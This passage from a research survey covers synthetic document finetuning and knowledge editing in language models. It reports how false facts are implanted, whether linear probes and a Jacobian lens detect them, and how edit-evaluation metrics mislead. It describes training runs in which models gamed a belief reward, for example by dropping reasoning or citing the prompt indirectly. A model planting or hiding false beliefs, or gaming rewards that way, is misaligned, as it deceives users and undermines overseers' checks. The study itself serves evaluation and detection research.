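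Both SDF and the system prompt usually produced this reversal, except for the most egregious facts. But prompted beliefs collapsed under challenge, so a model can pass a standard truth probe without holding the claim firmly. The probe may respond to whatever the model is currently treating as true, including claims in its instructions. However, when the researchers added the warning about false finetuning, probe scores fell more for prompted models than for SDF models.

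The adversarial version tests whether any single direction reveals the implanted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 topics to separate true statements from false ones, then tested it on the remaining topic. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from simply detecting which topics appeared in synthetic documents.

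These probes correctly identified most implanted falsehoods, whatever method was used to implant them. But they missed all the SDF facts from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that no linear probe can distinguish the model's representations of those facts from genuine knowledge. The failure of these probes does not establish this, since a probe trained on more topics, or on another layer, might succeed.

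The result for events after the cutoff is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the model had never learned what really happened and so had no conflicting knowledge for a probe to find. The three earlier events are more informative, since SDF had to override existing knowledge, but three out of five is a small sample. When the probe's training set left out the implanted true facts, the probe also detected more of the pre-cutoff falsehoods, though still not all. SDF evidently leaves traces of synthetic text in addition to any trace of falsehood.

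Even when a probe detects a claim, the model may not disbelieve it. Slocum and colleagues decomposed one adversarial probe using a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into more interpretable components. Some components responded to conspiracy theories or false geography, as expected, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things described as normal. The synthetic documents use words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text, so the probe may have partly learned to detect claims that the documents present as surprising.

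### Beliefs supplied in the prompt

Ordinary SDF needs a new training run for every fact. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that believes whatever false fact appears between special tags in its system prompt. Each training document followed a prompt stating the fact it assumed, and the model learned to predict only the document. The training data also included documents about true facts and ordinary questions with the tag missing, empty or irrelevant, so that the model would behave normally when the prompt contained no relevant fact.

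They call this prompt-conditioned SDF and tested it mainly on Qwen3-8B, with facts that the model hadn't seen in training. The belief rate is the share of answers that follow the fact without citing the prompt in either the answer or the model's written reasoning. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

Sutradhar and Roger describe this growth as roughly logarithmic in the number of facts, but most of it came from the first hundred facts, and the next hundredfold increase added only 0.21. The test facts also came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 0.16 after 100 training facts and 0.6 after 4,000.

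The method may not scale well. The larger Qwen3.6-27B followed the supplied fact in about 90% of cases, but it usually cited the prompt when it did. At most 20% of its answers followed the fact without citing the prompt.

To reduce such citations, Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning, which trains a model to give answers that earn a reward. An answer earned the reward if it followed the fact and never named the prompt as its source. This raised the belief rate, which then matched that of ordinary SDF on some tests.

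The reward is almost the same as the measure of belief, so a higher score after this training is weak evidence of deeper belief. A model can get a high reward either by treating the fact as knowledge or by still treating it as an instruction but no longer saying so. Several failed runs show how easily a model can score high without deeper belief. In one, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and reached a belief rate of 1.0. In another, the reward allowed indirect references to the prompt. The belief rate was 0.95, but on direct questions, 78–93% of the answers that agreed with the fact cited the prompt.

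### Reading for signs of falsity

Sutradhar and Roger therefore added a measure that the reward didn't cover. It uses a Jacobian lens, which shows which words a hidden state in the middle of the network makes more likely. For each layer, the lens estimates a matrix J that describes how small changes in that layer's hidden state h affect the final hidden state. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

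They counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were words such as "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Such words should appear if a model represents a claim as false internally but still answers as if it were true. The table gives the average count in layers 16 to 28, measured just after the supplied fact.

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
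| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| Ordinary SDF | Other false facts | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The model with prompt-conditioned SDF shows almost no difference between true and false facts. But the trained models also seem to have become less likely to register falsehood anywhere in a system prompt. When the researchers put well-known falsehoods in the system prompt without the tags, the count was 1.74 in the original model and 0.31–0.34 in the trained ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change the results, so an outdated lens is probably not the reason for the drop.

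A count could also be low because the model continues the supplied text without assessing it. If the count measured disbelief, the model should abandon facts with higher counts more often when a user objects. The model with reinforcement learning did so, and the rank correlation between the count and how often it kept to the fact was −0.37. Before reinforcement learning, the correlation was 0.03.

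### Mentions of the fact where it doesn't belong

SDF has its own forms of leakage. One implanted claim was that an advisory committee had unanimously backed Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. When asked in general how regulators assess drugs for rare neurological diseases, a model trained on this claim brought up Relyvrio and its invented trial results. Slocum and colleagues found that models trained using SDF without the tag and the web pages made such mentions much more often than the unedited model, even on questions only distantly related to the claim.

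The web pages reduce this effect by keeping some of the training text ordinary. The tag comes before every synthetic document, but the model is never trained to predict it, so it learns to bring up the claim mainly when the tag is present. Even with both measures, the edited models mentioned the implanted facts somewhat more often than the unedited model did. When asked whether they held any surprising beliefs, they often gave the implanted one.

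This complicates the tests of related use, which score a model higher for bringing the claim into a task. A model that mentions the claim too readily will do well on them for the wrong reason. A useful check is to count how often the model mentions the claim when answering unrelated questions. Its belief should be judged deep only if the claim appears where it is relevant and stays out of other answers.

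### Real and fictional entities

SDF can also change a model's judgement of things that the documents never mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, call this reality drift. They ask whether an entity is real or fictional, begin the answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of the next word:

P("real") = p(real) / (p(real) + p(fictional))

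They measure drift as the average for real entities, such as penicillin, minus the average for unreal ones, which are either well-known fictional entities or names invented for the test.

Most of their experiments used documents that describe a hidden behaviour, such as concern for animal welfare, and mention invented organizations. The table gives averages over four behaviours, in percentage points. To make "grafted" models, the researchers ran SDF on the version of the model from before assistant training, then added the resulting weight change to the finished assistant.

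| Model | Real minus invented | Real minus known fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unedited | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, ordinary SDF | 31.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 69.7 | 63.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, unedited | 78.0 | 86.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordinary SDF | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, grafted | 66.1 | 81.2 |

After ordinary SDF, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. The drift was smaller when Nutter and colleagues implanted simple false facts in the same model, and separation from invented entities fell from 87.3 to 67.4. Sutradhar and Roger ran a version of this test on Qwen3-8B. Separation from invented entities fell from 0.938 to an average of 0.620 across 25 models that each learned one false fact, but only to 0.842 with prompt-conditioned SDF.

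The separation can shrink even if a model still distinguishes real entities from invented ones as well as before. Suppose a model gives real entities a probability of 0.98 and invented ones 0.02, and training then makes it more likely to answer "real" about everything by adding 4 to the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The probabilities rise to nearly 1 and about 0.53. The separation falls from 0.96 to 0.47, but every real entity still ranks above every invented one. Sutradhar and Roger write that taking the difference cancels a general preference for "real", but this fails when the probabilities for real entities are already close to 1.

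Such a shift doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on how the entities rank. Nutter and colleagues report AUROC for truth probes applied to statements about the entities. After ordinary SDF, it fell from 0.84 to 0.65 on Qwen3-14B, so that model did lose some ability to tell the entities apart. On Llama-3.3-70B it fell only from 0.84 to 0.82, so much of the larger model's drift may be a new tendency to say "real".

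Putting a tag before each document, as Slocum and colleagues did in *Believe It or Not*, removed much of the drift. In Qwen3-14B, the tag lowered the average P("real") for invented entities from 59% to 28%, though the model also showed the intended behaviour less. The models in that paper may therefore have drifted less than those in the table.

Grafting also helped with simple false facts. It kept the separation at 80.5 and the average score on tests of general ability at 78.1, close to the original 78.9. Ordinary SDF lowered the ability score to 63.6. The grafted models believed the false facts somewhat less, at 82% compared with 93% for ordinary SDF. To test whether weaker belief explained the smaller side effects, Nutter and colleagues checked an earlier point in ordinary SDF training, when belief was 84%. The separation was 60.3 and the ability score 66.3, so most of the advantage must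 come from where the training started.

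## Checks of the metrics themselves

Which editing method looks better can depend on how the answers are scored, so some researchers test the scoring itself. They rescore the same edits by a different rule, or make the edits more disruptive and see whether the score changes.

### How teacher forcing and cut-off answers raise scores

Yang and colleagues found that edits succeeded much less often under a realistic evaluation than under the usual one. They tested on QAEdit, their set of 19,249 questions from three question-answering datasets, where each edit gives the model the reference answer, such as the name of Grete Stern's husband. To find the cause of the drop, they changed one part of the evaluation at a time on 3,000 of these questions, making each edit in a fresh copy of Llama-3-8B.

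The table orders their results from the usual evaluation to the realistic one, and each row adds one change to the row above. WISE stores edits in a second copy of some weights and uses a router to choose between the copies.

| Evaluation | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customary | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
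| Free generation replaces teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| A model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The answer runs to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT, the last step lowered scores the most. The usual evaluation cuts the output to the length of the reference answer, which hides anything the model writes after that point.

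Teacher forcing matters less when the test repeats the exact wording of the edit. Without the added instruction, switching to free generation lowered ROME's score by 1.8 points and MEMIT's by 3.6, and left fine-tuning's unchanged. The edits had already made nearly every token of the answer the top choice after that question, so there were few mistakes to carry forward. Letting the answers run on then lowered the three editors' scores by between 42 and 80 points.

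Some of that loss is weak evidence about whether the model holds the new fact. Asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, one edited model wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then repeated the name. The judge's instructions count repeated answers as incorrect. That rule is reasonable for a test of usable output, but this model had clearly learned to give the new answer and only failed to stop. In another case, the extra text did affect the fact. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, the model wrote that April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd. It is unclear how much of the loss comes from repetition alone.

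The two evaluations also disagree after many edits. Fine-tuning scored 92.5% under the usual evaluation and 22.9% under the realistic one after 1,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core metric, because editors that change the weights aggressively often do well under teacher forcing and much worse without it.

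### The same edits scored by probability and by output

*SUIT*, which introduces an editor of the same name, scores each set of CounterFact edits in two ways. One is the usual two-answer comparison. The other requires every token of the expected answer to be the model's top choice, given the correct earlier tokens.

The stricter test uses teacher forcing and fails the whole answer if any token is wrong, so it is equivalent to free generation with greedy decoding. If the answer's first token is the model's top choice, greedy decoding produces it, and the second token is then predicted from the correct context, as are the tokens after it. Teacher forcing therefore inflates scores only when the evaluator gives partial credit. The test still doesn't cover anything after the answer.

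The table shows results in per cent for 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, made in batches of 100. The test included only facts that the unedited model had answered correctly. NSE is a locate-then-edit method that changes selected neurons.

| Editor | Efficacy, two-answer | Efficacy, all tokens | Specificity, two-answer | Specificity, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 93.0 | 9.9 | 35.8 | 1.3 |
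| NSE | 83.7 | 1.4 | 98.0 | 62.2 |
| MEMIT | 90.8 | 76.2 | 71.1 | 28.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 99.7 | 97.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 |
| SUIT | 100.0 | 99.7 | 84.4 | 74.2 |

After editing with NSE, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 83.7% of the facts, but it would write the new answer for only 1.4%. The choice of score also changes the measured gap between editors. SUIT leads AlphaEdit on specificity by 12 points when the score compares the probabilities of the two answers, and by 43 points under the stricter test of what the model would write.

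The gap between two-answer and strict specificity widens as edits accumulate. Between 1,000 and 5,000 edits, SUIT's two-answer specificity fell only from 84.4% to 83.2%, while its strict specificity fell from 74.2% to 19.5%. After 5,000 edits, the model still gave most of the old answers a higher probability than the edit's new answer, but it would no longer write them. Some of these failures may be changes of wording, since a model that now starts with "the" fails the strict test even if it then gives the right answer.

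### Reference answers that the model never gave

Specificity tests usually compare the edited model's answer with a reference answer from the dataset, which may differ from the model's answer before the edit. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu and colleagues asked the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's specificity questions. Only 33% of its responses agreed with the reference answer, as judged by GPT-5 nano.

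Some of the disagreement comes from the dataset. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) includes a zsRE question about the age of the actress in a certain television role, for which the expected answer is "age 44".

Liu and colleagues then scored the unedited model separately on the zsRE questions where it agreed with the reference and those where it did not, and did the same with CounterFact. The usual score is token accuracy under teacher forcing for zsRE and the two-answer comparison for CounterFact.

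| Questions | Share of questions | Exact match | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, model agrees with the reference | 33% | 0.5 | 40.6 |
| zsRE, model disagrees | 67% | 0.0 | 37.6 |
| CounterFact, model agrees | 51% | 35.7 | 97.6 |
| CounterFact, model disagrees | 49% | 0.0 | 81.2 |

On zsRE, token accuracy is nearly the same whether or not the model knows the answer, so much of it must come from predictable endings such as "Institute of Technology". If an edit erased every fact the model knows, which covers 33% of the questions, and its accuracy on those questions fell to the 37.6% it scores on the rest, overall token accuracy would drop by only one point, from 38.6% to 37.6%.

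The two-answer comparison does better. The same calculation for CounterFact gives a fall from 89.6% to 81.2%. A pass on a question where the model disagrees with the reference isn't necessarily an error, because the model may favour the old answer over the new one without favouring it over every other answer.

*SUIT* found the same mismatch in a different way. It tried to keep only the zsRE records whose reference answers Llama-3 would write itself, and 144 of 19,086 remained. The model often opened with a word such as "the" instead of the answer. *SUIT* therefore compared the edited model's responses with those it gave before the edit.

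### Top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues also drop the reference answer. They give the model a question before and after editing and compare the two distributions for the next token. One of their measures is KL divergence, and the other is top-k overlap:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

where A and B are the sets of the k most probable tokens before and after the edit. Suppose the five most probable continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is in" are "Paris", "the", "France", "central" and "a". If an edit replaces "France" with "Italy" and keeps the other four, the top-5 overlap is 80%.

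The measures were tested by varying λ, MEMIT's weight on preserving old associations. For each of five values of λ, MEMIT made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in a single batch.

| λ | Exact match | Two-answer score | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 | 94.1 |
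| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 | 84.0 |
| 15,000 (usual) | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 | 74.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 | 72.3 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 | 71.8 |

The two-answer score stayed between 87.1 and 89.7 in the edited models, while KL divergence grew by a factor of 37. At the usual setting, the edits changed the model's top next token for almost a quarter of the prompts but lowered the two-answer score by only 1.6 points. Someone who looked only at that score would conclude that 2,000 edits had almost no side effects.

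### How strong the case against the usual scores is

Liu and colleagues describe the existing specificity metrics as weakly correlated with the strength of preservation, but their own figures don't support this for the two-answer comparison on CounterFact. They use Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two measures put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The six rows of the table make 15 pairs. The two-answer score misorders one of them, the unedited model (89.3) and the most cautious edit (89.7), so τ is 0.87. It ranks the five edited models in the correct order.

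The score also changed more in other models. On CounterFact, its τ was 0.97 for GPT-2 XL and 1.00 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the score fell by 17 points from the unedited model to the least protected one. It is fair to criticize the score for moving very little in Llama-3, but not for moving in the wrong order.

On zsRE, token accuracy is a worse measure of specificity than the paper's statistics suggest. Liu and colleagues report the absolute value of τ, which is 0.60 for token accuracy with Llama-3. But token accuracy rose as the edits became more disruptive, from 38.5% in the unedited model to 43.4% at the usual λ, which makes it worse than a specificity score uncorrelated with disruption.

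The ranking that Liu and colleagues use as a benchmark favours the new measures, KL divergence and top-k overlap. It orders the edits by how far each one shifts the edited matrix's output for keys that it should preserve. The new measures also capture how much has changed, only later in the network. Their agreement with the ranking is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show that the ranking or the new measures track lost facts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of preservation doesn't fully determine specificity.

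The new measures also use only the token position immediately after the question, which has little to do with the fact when a model opens with a standard phrase. *SUIT* reports that after AlphaEdit made 1,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, the first token of the response was unchanged for 94.4% of the unrelated questions and the first two for 94.1%, but the first three were unchanged for only 50.5% and the first four for 41.6%. Top-1 overlap compares only the first token, so it would have put preservation at 94.4%.

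Top-k overlap also ignores the order of the k tokens and their probabilities. Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in" from 0.90 to 0.02 and raises that of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.90. If the top five tokens are the same before and after, top-5 overlap is 100% even though the model now gives the wrong city, while the KL divergence is about 3.4 nats. Conversely, if "Paris" stays at 0.95 and the edit only reshuffles the very improbable tokens behind it, top-10 overlap can fall sharply even though no user would notice a difference. Reporting top-1 and top-5 overlap together with KL divergence reveals the first problem and makes the second easier to recognize.

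### Whether every change is harm

A measure of change can be high either because edits damaged a fact or because they changed how the model phrases its answers. All the zsRE edits pair a question with a short answer, so 2,000 of them may teach the model to answer briefly. A model that used to write "The clock tower was built in 1859" and now writes "1859" still has the fact, but the first token of its answer is different.

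Liu and colleagues' results suggest that counting changed tokens as damage penalized some improvements. With MEMIT at the usual λ, only 43.6% of Llama-3's top tokens on zsRE stayed the same, but exact matches with the reference answers rose from 0.2% to 5.2%, so at least some of the changed tokens came from responses that had moved closer to the reference. This metric would also count desired ripple effects as damage if the test questions covered them.

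A new answering style counts as a side effect if the model needs to behave exactly as before, but not if the goal is to find out whether an edit overwrote other facts. The second goal would require comparing what the responses mean before and after the edit, for instance with a model as judge, and using KL divergence to find the questions worth checking.

### Ten editors under the new measures

Liu and colleagues compared ten editors on the same task, again with 2,000 edits in one batch. The table shows results for six of the editors on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

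| Editor | Efficacy | Two-answer specificity | KL divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.6 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 83.4 | 0.09 | 97.7 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 87.7 | 0.43 | 76.8 |
| EMMET | 99.8 | 87.3 | 0.54 | 74.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 95.6 | 87.2 | 0.63 | 71.2 |
| PMET | 99.2 | 83.9 | 1.15 | 61.2 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 49.2 | 5.62 | 2.6 |

WISE preserved the most by the new measures, but it also installed few of the edits, so overlap is only informative alongside efficacy.

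WISE also had lower two-answer specificity than every other editor except RLEdit, even though its top token had hardly changed, so the new measures must have missed something. This may be because WISE's router reacts to the longer input in the two-answer comparison, which feeds each candidate answer into the model along with the question. KL divergence and top-k overlap are computed from the question alone.

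The new measures separate AlphaEdit from MEMIT more clearly. AlphaEdit's projection is meant to protect existing knowledge, and its two-answer score was within half a point of MEMIT's. But it changed more of the top tokens and had a higher KL divergence, without installing more edits. On zsRE, AlphaEdit scored higher than MEMIT on the usual token accuracy (45.3% against 43.3%) but much lower on top-1 overlap (32.6% against 46.0%). This result is for a single large batch, and AlphaEdit's protection of earlier edits only applies over a series of edits.

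### Whether the ranking of editors depends on the metric

Pohl and colleagues tested this by editing GPT-J and GPT-2 XL, 16 facts at a time, with MEMIT, LoRA and two methods that leave the weights unchanged. One puts all 16 edits in the prompt, and the other retrieves only the four most similar to the question. The table gives accuracy in per cent for GPT-J on CounterFact, pooled over prompts where the answer should change and prompts where it should not.

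| Score | All edits in prompt | Retrieved edits | MEMIT | LoRA | Unedited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-answer comparison | 79.4 | 80.0 | 86.6 | 68.8 | 61.4 |
| Token accuracy, teacher forcing | 39.1 | 36.5 | 31.2 | 35.6 | 9.5 |
| Expected answer appears in 20 generated tokens | 51.1 | 50.5 | 46.2 | 44.2 | 20.0 |

Of the four editors, MEMIT ranks first under the two-answer comparison, third on generated text and last under token accuracy. (Pohl and colleagues write that it did worst on both generated text and token accuracy, but in their table LoRA scores lower on generated text.) The order is similar in GPT-2 XL. The two-answer comparison is CounterFact's default score, so a paper that uses only the default would not show this reversal.

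Unedited GPT-J scored highest on RippleEdits, at 54.3%, when scoring was based on generated text. By design, the dataset includes some questions that the unedited model already answers correctly, so an editing method can get a high pooled score without changing the model.

The ranking of editing methods also changes with the number of edits. With one edit at a time, GPT-J's accuracy on MQuAKE's chained questions was 37.7% when the edit was put in the prompt and 14.8% when it was made with MEMIT. With 2,048 edits, which no longer fit in the prompt, accuracy was 6.9% for prompting and 11.7% for MEMIT.

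Yang and colleagues' results contain an even larger reversal. On QAEdit with Llama-3-8B, GRACE ranked second of five editors under the usual evaluation, with 99.9%, and last under the realistic one, with 1.8%. ROME rose from third to first.

Liu and colleagues asked whether each metric ranks the ten editors in the same order on CounterFact and zsRE. With Llama-3, τ between the two rankings was 0.98 for efficacy and 0.97 for top-1 overlap, but −0.09 for the usual specificity scores. The specificity comparison isn't fair, because it uses the two-answer score on one dataset and token accuracy on the other. Exact match uses the same rule on both, and its τ was 0.28. Top-1 overlap was more stable than exact match in all three models, though its τ was only 0.47 in GPT-2 XL. Several editors are also nearly tied, so their order is partly due to chance. On CounterFact, MEMIT, NAMET, PRUNE and RECT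 all had two-answer scores between 87.7% and 87.9%.

Pohl and colleagues found almost no difference between edited and unedited models on most of their general benchmark tasks, but the unedited models were often already close to guessing. GPT-J scored 20.8% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 20%, so its score there could not show whether editing had done damage. LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, was more useful. Editing GPT-2 XL with LoRA, 64 edits at a time, lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA from 51.2% to 1.6%.

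### Agreement with human ratings

Scores of generated text also need checking, because a program or another model judges whether the text is right. Pohl and colleagues had people rate the responses to 200 prompts and compared the ratings with the automatic judgments. They chose 150 of these prompts because at least one editor's first match came late in the text, where false matches are most likely.

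The simplest scoring method counts an answer as correct if the expected string appears anywhere in the text. It made mistakes that a reader would notice at once. After "Alcide De Gasperi worked in", one model wrote about the Italian Parliament and, several sentences later, said that he was born in Rome. The answer was marked correct because the text contained "Rome". In another case, the method rejected "Lithium" because of the capital letter and accepted the answer only when "lithium" appeared later. False matches were more common in texts longer than about 30 tokens.

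The table shows how often each automatic verdict agreed with the human one, for GPT-J responses of 24 tokens.

| Dataset | String match | Qwen2.5-32B as judge | Mistral-7B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE | 88.2% | 90.3% | 62.5% |
| CounterFact | 91.7% | 95.5% | 64.7% |
| MQuAKE | 89.7% | 89.7% | 65.4% |
| RippleEdits | 89.6% | 90.3% | 75.7% |

The larger judge was slightly better than string matching, and the smaller one was far worse, so readers need to know which model judged the answers to interpret a score. The larger judge's lead of up to four points over string matching is small for a sample of this size. Agreement should be higher on ordinary prompts than on this set, which was chosen for its difficult cases.

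Song and colleagues reported in 2024 that their automatic scores were consistent with human ratings. Besides the text-based score, they proposed a meaning-based score, which uses a separate model to check whether the response implies the new fact and contradicts the old one.

They also measured whether an edit changes the style or length of the response, which the other metrics leave out. An edit should change only the fact, so they removed the old and new answers from the original and edited responses and measured how similar the remaining text was. When they used IKE to give ChatGPT CounterFact edits through its prompt, the text-based editing score was 88.5, but the wording similarity was only 22.0. Their own editor, which revises the finished response, scored 97.0 and 92.7. They had selected its training examples with the same editing scores, which probably raised its editing score here.

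### What each measure detects and misses

The prompts limit what any of these measures can detect. They detect leakage caused by mentioning the edited subject only if the prompt mentions that subject, as in CounterFact+, and they detect surface compliance only if the test also offers the old answer as a choice.

| Measure | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Two-answer comparison | Whether the new answer is more probable than the old one | Any third answer, and the size of the lead |
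| Likelihood margin | How far one answer leads the other | Whether the model would write either |
| Token accuracy under teacher forcing | How many of the answer's tokens rank first | Whether the model would get past a wrong first token; easily predicted endings inflate it |
| All tokens ranked first | Whether greedy decoding gives the answer immediately | Correct answers in other words, and anything written after the answer |
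| String match in generated text | Whether the answer appears in what the model writes | Other names for the answer, and whether a match is accidental |
| Model as judge | Correct answers in any wording | Errors that the judge itself makes; results depend on its instructions |
| KL divergence at one position | Any shift in the next-token probabilities | Changes later in the response, and whether a shift is harmful |
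| Top-k overlap | Replacement of the most likely next tokens | Reordering among those tokens, and changes later in the response |
| Perplexity and general benchmarks | Broad damage to the model | The loss of single facts, and any loss on tasks where the model was already guessing |
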